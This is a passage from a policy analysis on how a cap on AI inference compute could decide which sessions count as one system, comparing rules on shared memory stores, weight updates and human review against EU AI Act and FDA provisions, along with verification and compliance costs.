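Weight updates raise a similar problem. If Cursor moved a running conversation to a new Composer checkpoint, it would remain one thread on Chalmers's view. On Beckmann and Butlin's view, the answer would depend on whether a small change in the weights counts as a new model, since the updated model would probably rebuild very similar internal states.

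Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the view that the individual is a model together with a stable character, such as the helpful assistant that developers train it to be. This view probably best supports the claim that all of a model's sessions are one AI, because the same character appears in millions of conversations at once. But the character would appear in them even without memory, shared stores or learning from users. On this view, the sessions would be one individual because of a common cause, and adding or removing links between them would make little difference.

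Beckmann and Butlin do not expect a single correct answer, and cite other researchers who think language models can be counted at different levels for different purposes. A regulator could do the same. A law about the welfare of AI might have to count individuals that could suffer, while a law about computing speed can group sessions by whether they work together.

### What a computation cap is meant to limit

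Aguirre wants caps on computation to keep AI from becoming too powerful and from operating too quickly.

Neither limit measures whether sessions share a goal. A single small agent can pursue a harmful goal with a millionth of the compute the inference cap allows, while a service that exceeds the cap may have no goal beyond answering each user's questions. Aguirre would address this problem separately, by making developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, broad abilities and superior intelligence, and by requiring guarantees of safety and control before developers build or release the most dangerous ones.

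Shared knowledge can make AI more powerful, but it builds up over months and years, so his limit on total computation suits it better than his limit on speed. Patel's scenario is difficult for the speed limit because each copy could work at an ordinary pace for its own customer, connected to the others only by an occasional update. If a regulator counted these sessions separately, the inference cap would not restrict them, even if the model had learned every job in the economy.

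Coordinated action comes closest to what the inference cap is for. If 1,000 agents divide a research problem and read each other's results as they work, they can finish much sooner than any one of them could. Having 1,000 agents book flights for 1,000 customers doesn't make any of the bookings faster. Research agents working for rival companies may have no common goal, but if they read each other's findings in a public store, the field could still advance too fast for people to follow.

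Aguirre recommends combining AI tools into sophisticated systems as long as people can oversee them. Ten agents that share notes and wait for an engineer to check each stage would easily meet that condition. A hundred thousand agents that build on each other's results every few seconds would leave the engineer no time to check anything, even if each agent were no more capable than one of the ten.

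## Where a rule could draw the line

No law appears to limit how fast an AI system may run, so no legislature has had to decide which sessions make up one system. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the best-known compute thresholds: 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act, 10^26 FLOP in a US executive order no longer in force, and similar benchmarks in the UK's voluntary approach. All of them apply to training, and none creates a duty for inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this gap could undermine training thresholds altogether.

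Aguirre's definitions come closest to a published line for an inference cap. They count any influence between computations, however weak or slow, and do not mention memory or shared stores. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) instead measures inference per user request, which keeps every request separate. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) discusses counting all the compute used to develop and deploy a model, which in effect groups sessions by the model they use.

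*Article II*, from If Anyone Builds It, is part of a draft treaty that accompanies a book on superintelligence. It counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, exchange data at more than 25 gigabits per second, or "are networked to perform workloads together". The speed limit would rarely matter for agents that share notes, since a 25-gigabit connection can carry about 1.5 million notes of 1,000 tokens each second. The wording about joint workloads might cover such agents, but the treaty does not specify whether a shared store is enough. It treats any process that optimises a model's weights as training, so a five-hour weight update would count as a training run, but adding a note to the context would not.

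In *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research comes closest to a rule for when to count agents together. He argues against relying on inference compute, partly because it is unclear what counts as one run. An agent may store a result that another agent later uses without knowing where it came from. He would instead limit how many actions agents can take before a human has to step in. If one agent passes its results to another, their actions form an "action graph", and the limit applies to the whole graph. A central controller could keep track of it, or the agents could report their actions to each other. Osogami has no solution for agents that help each other by chance. This is a serious gap for shared stores, because an agent that records a workaround usually doesn't know who will use it.

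### Laws on products that change after release

Existing laws give more guidance on when a changed product needs a new check. The AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. If these systems continue to learn after release, Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a recruitment system might learn from the careers of people it shortlisted but have no data on how the people it rejected would have done. One applicant's session then affects another's, but the law requires the developer to address the bias, not to add up the computation across sessions.

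Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system that is substantially modified counts legally as a new system, and the provider must have it assessed again. The article makes an exception for systems that keep learning, if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them in the original assessment. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study by the Brussels think tank CERRE, this exception can cover learning from users' interactions and feedback, as long as the changes stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. A system updated every five hours could therefore go through about 1,750 versions a year without a new assessment.

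CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. It also describes a hospital where one system scores the risk of surgery and passes the score to another that watches for complications afterwards. The first system's provider releases an update covered by its plan, which slightly changes what the scores mean. The monitoring system may then miss patients in danger, even though nobody has changed it. An inference cap would face a similar problem if regulators examined each session or store separately, because the effect comes from the connection between them.

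General-purpose models such as GPT-4o have separate rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does to a model after its main training run starts, including updates after release, as part of the same model's life, so an update does not create a new model. The provider still has to keep its documentation current and assess serious risks continuously.

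A different rule applies if another company modifies the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that company becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that this test never applies to the original provider.

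This can give two companies different results for the same work. Suppose the original developer and an outside company each train the model on 2 billion tokens every five hours, as in the earlier example, using 1.2×10^21 FLOP each time. The original model took 3×10^24 FLOP to train, like DeepSeek-V3. If a regulator added the updates together, the outside company would pass one third of that original compute after 174 days. The original developer could keep training indefinitely, and it would legally still be the same model.

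The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models with fines since 2 August 2026. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The high-risk requirements do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Omnibus had entered into force. The law firm Arthur Cox gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses such as recruitment, education and law enforcement.

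The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a similar idea to medical devices. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For instance, a manufacturer could retrain software that finds fractures on X-rays to work with new scanners, provided each version passes the agreed tests. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

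All these provisions regulate change and review, and none treats separate sessions as one. Two hospitals that receive the same update still have two devices, even if the update was trained on data from patients at both. But a cap could borrow the method of approving changes in advance. An operator would declare which sessions its memory and updates can connect, how quickly information can travel between them, and who checks it. The operator would need new approval only to go beyond that plan.

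### Seven rules and five cases

The seven rules below are illustrations. None is an existing proposal for an inference cap, although the rule based on causal links resembles Aguirre's definition.

| Rule | Which sessions count together |
|---|---|
| Causal link | Sessions connected by any chain of influence, however slow |
| Shared weights | Sessions that run on the same model |
| Shared store | Sessions of different users that can read and write to the same store |
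| 24-hour limit | Sessions connected by a link that takes less than 24 hours |
| Human review | Sessions connected by a link that no person has to approve |
| Common task | Sessions that work towards the same result |
| Separate metering | None, but memory synthesis and training count as systems of their own |

Memory synthesis here means background work such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's dreaming.

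The five cases use the example session of 2×10^13 FLOP/s, and each contains only the link described:

- **Private memory:** each user has notes that only her own sessions can read.
- **Company store:** 100,000 agents at one company read and write to the same notes while they work.
- **Quarterly retraining:** a developer trains on users' conversations and releases a new version every three months, after people have tested it.
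- **Five-hour updates:** software turns users' reactions into new weights, tests them automatically and puts them into service.
- **Service-wide store:** 5 million simultaneous sessions read and write to one collection of lessons.

The first row of the table shows the right result if the cap is meant to count sessions together when they can build on each other's work while they run. The other rows show the result under each rule. "Everyone" means all the service's sessions count together.

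| Rule | Private memory | Company store | Quarterly retraining | Five-hour updates | Service-wide store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Purpose of the cap* | *Each user* | *The company* | *Separate* | *Separate, except long-running agents* | *Everyone* |
| Causal link | Each user | The company | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| Shared weights | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
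| Shared store | Separate | The company | Separate | Separate | Everyone |
| 24-hour limit | Each user | The company | Separate | Everyone | Everyone |
| Human review | Each user | The company, unless people approve the notes | Separate | Everyone | Everyone, unless people approve the notes |
| Common task | Only agents on one task | Only agents on one task | Separate | Separate | Only agents on one task |
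| Separate metering | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate |

The causal-link rule captures everything that passes between sessions, but it joins far too many of them. Under quarterly retraining, it joins the sessions of two people who chat at the same time only because their model learned from the same earlier conversations. A service with 5 million sessions running at once would reach the cap as soon as it released one model trained on its users' chats.

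The shared-weights rule would limit the popularity of even a service that had no memory and never learned from its users. It would be very hard to apply to models that anybody can download, because a copy on someone's laptop would count as part of the same system as strangers' copies around the world, and nobody would know how much compute they used in total. The rule would also miss agents that use different models but share notes, as Mistral and Claude did in the banking experiment.

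A rule based on writable stores gives the expected result for both stores and for retraining. It wrongly treats a user's own agents as separate, but they use so little computation that the error hardly matters. To cover dreaming, the rule should count a store as writable if anything from a session can enter it automatically. It would also need to include message boards and shared inboxes, where agents can also leave each other notes.

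Under the 24-hour limit, updates every five hours would count as a link between everyone, including people whose one-hour chats end long before the next update. Lowering the limit to two hours would solve this for short chats and still cover both stores, but it would miss an agent that receives an update halfway through 12 hours of work. Since no single limit suits both kinds of session, a regulator could set the limit at twice the length of the longest session, which would give an operator a reason to keep sessions short.

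Human review can slow the exchange to a pace people can follow, which is part of what Aguirre wants, though it doesn't reduce the amount of computation that works together. Review serves this purpose only if the reviewers read what they approve. If each of the 5 million sessions wrote one 100-token note an hour, keeping up would take about 25,000 people reading 330 tokens a minute without a break. The company with 100,000 agents would need about 500. Most operators would review a sample or limit how many notes agents can share.

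The common-task rule seems natural for a research project that a thousand agents have divided among themselves. It is less clear for customer service, where "help this customer" and "reduce the number of complaints" both reasonably describe what an agent is doing. If the rule doesn't require agents to exchange information, it also groups together two rival laboratories looking for the same cure without knowing of each other. If it does, it becomes a narrower version of the rules based on links and misses agents that learn from each other while doing different jobs.

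Separate metering would give the computation for dreaming or a weight update its own limit, so the rule would not have to define which sessions count as one system. By the earlier estimates, rereading 100 million users' histories every day would use 8% of the cap, eight times the reporting threshold, while training for a five-hour update would stay well below that threshold. The weakness is that 5 million agents could solve a problem together through a shared store and still count as 5 million small systems.

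| Rule | What it joins wrongly | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Causal link | People connected only by an old update | No exchange of information |
| Shared weights | People who only use the same model | Agents on different models that share notes |
| Shared store | Agents that have access but never read the notes | Links through updated weights |
| 24-hour limit | Short chats that end before an update arrives | Groups that exchange results once a day |
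| Human review | Short chats linked only by automatic updates | Fast groups whose notes people approve in bulk |
| Common task | Independent teams with the same aim | Lessons passed between different jobs |
| Separate metering | Nothing | Agents that work together as they run |

Combining separate metering with the shared-store rule would handle most of the cases well. The store rule would join agents that exchange notes as they work, and metering would cover the computation that turns sessions into memories or new weights. Long-running agents would remain a problem if the weights were updated every five hours. An operator could reduce this problem by keeping each agent on the checkpoint it started with. A later agent might still learn from an earlier one through the weights, but the earlier agent could not learn from the later one that way, so the two could not keep improving on each other's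 results.

Even a good rule for joining sessions would not make the cap a general safeguard against groups of agents. If the 1,200 OpenAI agents that METR investigated had each used as much computation as the example session, their combined rate would have been 2.4×10^16 FLOP/s, which is 2.4% of the reporting threshold and far less than 1% of the cap.

### What an operator would have to prove

Regulators currently have to take developers' word for much simpler figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on self-reported training compute and have no independent technical way to check it. Aguirre's own proposal, in *Keep the Future Human*, would also rely on developers, who would have to supply "credible estimates" of Training Compute and highest inference rate to claim the liability exemption for smaller systems.

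The appendixes go further for large clusters. Chips in a fast-connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive data about their activity. Such hardware could measure the amount of computation but could not easily detect whether two sessions had read the same note, so each rule also needs records from software.

| Rule | Main evidence | How an operator might respond |
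|---|---|---|
| Causal link | Records of every memory, store and training dataset, and proof that no other link exists | Switch off memory and stop learning from users |
| Shared weights | A fingerprint of the weights used in each session | Offer many slightly different versions |
| Shared store | Permissions, with logs of what each session read and wrote | Move the exchange to email or another company's store |
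| 24-hour limit | The time each piece of information was recorded and first used, and release dates | Hold updates back for just over 24 hours |
| Human review | Who approved what, how long they took and what they changed | Approve notes without reading them |
| Common task | Instructions to the agents and the division of work | Describe one project as many small ones |
| Separate metering | Compute used by each memory or training job | Do the same work inside ordinary sessions |

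Much of this evidence already exists. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found that 15 have a technical basis in commercial products. All four cloud services he examined count the tokens in each request and can trace requests to an account. For the shared-store rule, an auditor could use logs like those Anthropic keeps for its memory stores. The auditor could identify every session with access, then exclude those that never opened a note.

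The causal-link rule is much harder to satisfy because an operator has to prove that something did not happen. It can show that its software doesn't insert one user's notes into another user's session, but an employee may have read one transcript and changed the instructions for all users. Sessions can also exchange information through the public internet. A presumption of dependence gives the operator a reason to look for such routes, although no log can cover them all.

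Fingerprinting is simpler for the shared-weights rule, because a program can calculate a short code from the weights that changes if any weight does. But because any small change produces a new code, the rule is easy to evade. An operator could divide its 5 million sessions among 100 trivially different versions, each running at 10^18 FLOP/s, or 1% of the cap. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) raises the same concern about compute measures in general, since developers could claim to have spread their compute across several models. A regulator would need to define how different two models must be to count as separate, which is as difficult as deciding when a modified model is new.

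Developers must also keep records long enough to check compliance. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, while Google keeps the corresponding records for 90 days under its standard arrangement. Thirty days would be enough to check a 24-hour limit, but not to reconstruct which conversations contributed to a quarterly release. Some OpenAI customers can also choose to have no data retained. A compliance log would not need to contain these customers' text, only the session number, the note number and the time of access.

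Even if a cooperative company keeps honest records, a rival may not trust them. Ansari tested each mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, covering three levels of capability in each of four roles, such as developer or user. Logs of what a model retrieved were not fully adequate against any of the 12, partly because whoever controls the logs can alter them. No mechanism was adequate against a state that operated the model. A domestic regulator that can inspect and fine companies might manage with ordinary logs, but a treaty between the United States and China would need something stronger.

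The model could run in a protected part of a chip that can prove which software it is using. Ansari expects this to become practical for inference in two to three years. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the size and speed of inference compute among the things a verification system might confirm. Confirming these would help inspectors check total inference compute, but they would still need to examine the software to see which sessions it connects.

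### Delaying, approving and splitting

A rule can change what operators do even if nobody breaks it. Under a 24-hour limit, Cursor would have a strong reason to release an update after 25 hours instead of five. This would be legal and would serve part of the rule's purpose, because a service could complete only 28 rounds of learning in 30 days instead of 144, and improvements that build on earlier ones would take longer.

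But the wait would probably make training worse. Jackson and colleagues expect data from older checkpoints to make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Cursor might respond by updating less often or collecting each day's data over a shorter period. The wait could also delay fixing a dangerous fault. The rule should therefore exempt returning to an older checkpoint and deleting a harmful note, since neither passes on anything new from users.

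A human-review rule creates a different incentive, which is to rush approvals if nobody checks how carefully reviewers read. A reviewer could approve 1,000 notes in a minute, and all 1,000 approvals would count as valid. Regulators could set a maximum reading speed, insert notes with deliberate errors to see whether reviewers reject them, or examine how often reviewers reject any notes. These checks would make approval more meaningful but also more expensive.

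The EU already faces this problem in deciding which systems are high-risk. VinciWorks' *EU publishes landmark high-risk AI guidance as compliance clock resets* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidance, a system can still be high-risk when a person is involved if its outputs influence decisions. Dividing its functions among several tools is also unlikely to take it out of the high-risk group if the tools together shape the result. An inference cap could likewise count 50 stores as one if an operator created them by splitting a service-wide store and copied every useful lesson between them.

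Metering background memory synthesis separately from ordinary sessions would leave a loophole. An operator could ask an agent to summarise other agents' transcripts during an ordinary session and save the result, and the work would not be counted as memory synthesis. The rule would have to classify computation by what it does, whatever the operator calls it. A weight update is easier to identify because the operator ends up with different weights.

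*Keep the Future Human* suggests that a governor could enforce a metered limit by licensing a fixed amount of training or inference and requiring new permission when it runs out. For memory synthesis, an operator might receive a daily allowance and have to justify any increase. If the licence system failed, though, users could lose a service they depend on, so the operator would need a reserve for routine work.

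### Costs to users and smaller companies

The most direct harm would come from a rule that restricted services because of harmless links between sessions. If retraining or shared weights brought a service up to the cap, its operator might limit the number of users or raise prices. Under the causal-link rule, the operator might stop correcting common mistakes by training on conversations, even though two users could not use the next quarterly release to work together. A shared-store rule would not restrict these services, but it would still limit a store that connected millions of active sessions.

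It would have its own drawback, because agents benefit from other agents' lessons. A customer might have to wait while an agent solved a problem that another had solved a minute earlier. But the company with 100,000 agents would be at only 2% of the cap, so it could keep its store and would mainly have to report it. An operator near the cap could divide its service into groups that do not exchange lessons. If useful lessons mostly apply to similar tasks, as they did in the banking experiment, a separate store for each type of work might preserve much of the benefit.

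Smaller companies have more reason to worry about paperwork than about the cap. A firm with 1,000 example agents would run at 2×10^16 FLOP/s, a fiftieth of the reporting level. But if its agents used a store run by a supplier that serves thousands of other firms, the firm could belong to a very large group without knowing the other members or being able to see their logs. It would make more sense to place the reporting duty on the supplier, which controls the permissions and can add up the sessions. Customers would need to report only the connections they had made themselves, such as an agent that copies notes from one supplier's store to another.

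The Commission also limited the burden on companies that modify general-purpose models. Most fine-tuning falls below the one-third threshold, and a company above it has to document only its own modification. CERRE warns against definitions so broad that companies avoid improving their systems for fear of new obligations. The same argument applies to human review, which a large laboratory can afford more easily than a start-up. Exempting groups below the reporting level would protect most small firms, although those that grew past it would see their costs rise suddenly.

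Privacy is harder to protect with a threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* notes that monitoring all uses of compute is more intrusive than watching for large training runs, because someone has to learn what the compute is for. The common-task rule would intrude the most, since it might require an inspector to read the instructions people give their agents. Logs of permissions and access reveal less, but they can still show that a lawyer's agent opened a file about a particular client. Replacing names with codes and having an independent auditor hold the key would reduce the exposure.

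A more basic objection is that a cap on inference might restrict the wrong activity. The think tank IFP proposes "pacing" AI research if automating it creates severe risks. One option is to move computing power and staff from the dangerous research to inference and new applications, so that more people benefit from existing AI. A cap that added together all users' inference on a popular model would hinder that shift.

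The two approaches conflict less if the cap treats sessions as one system only when they exchange results as they run. Ordinary users could then receive more computing power without their sessions counting as a larger system. Agents doing AI research also run on inference, so moving compute from research to inference would not by itself slow them down. A regulator that wanted to control the pace of their work would have to identify it by its purpose, while a cap with a shared-store rule could limit a large enough group of agents without knowing what they were researching.
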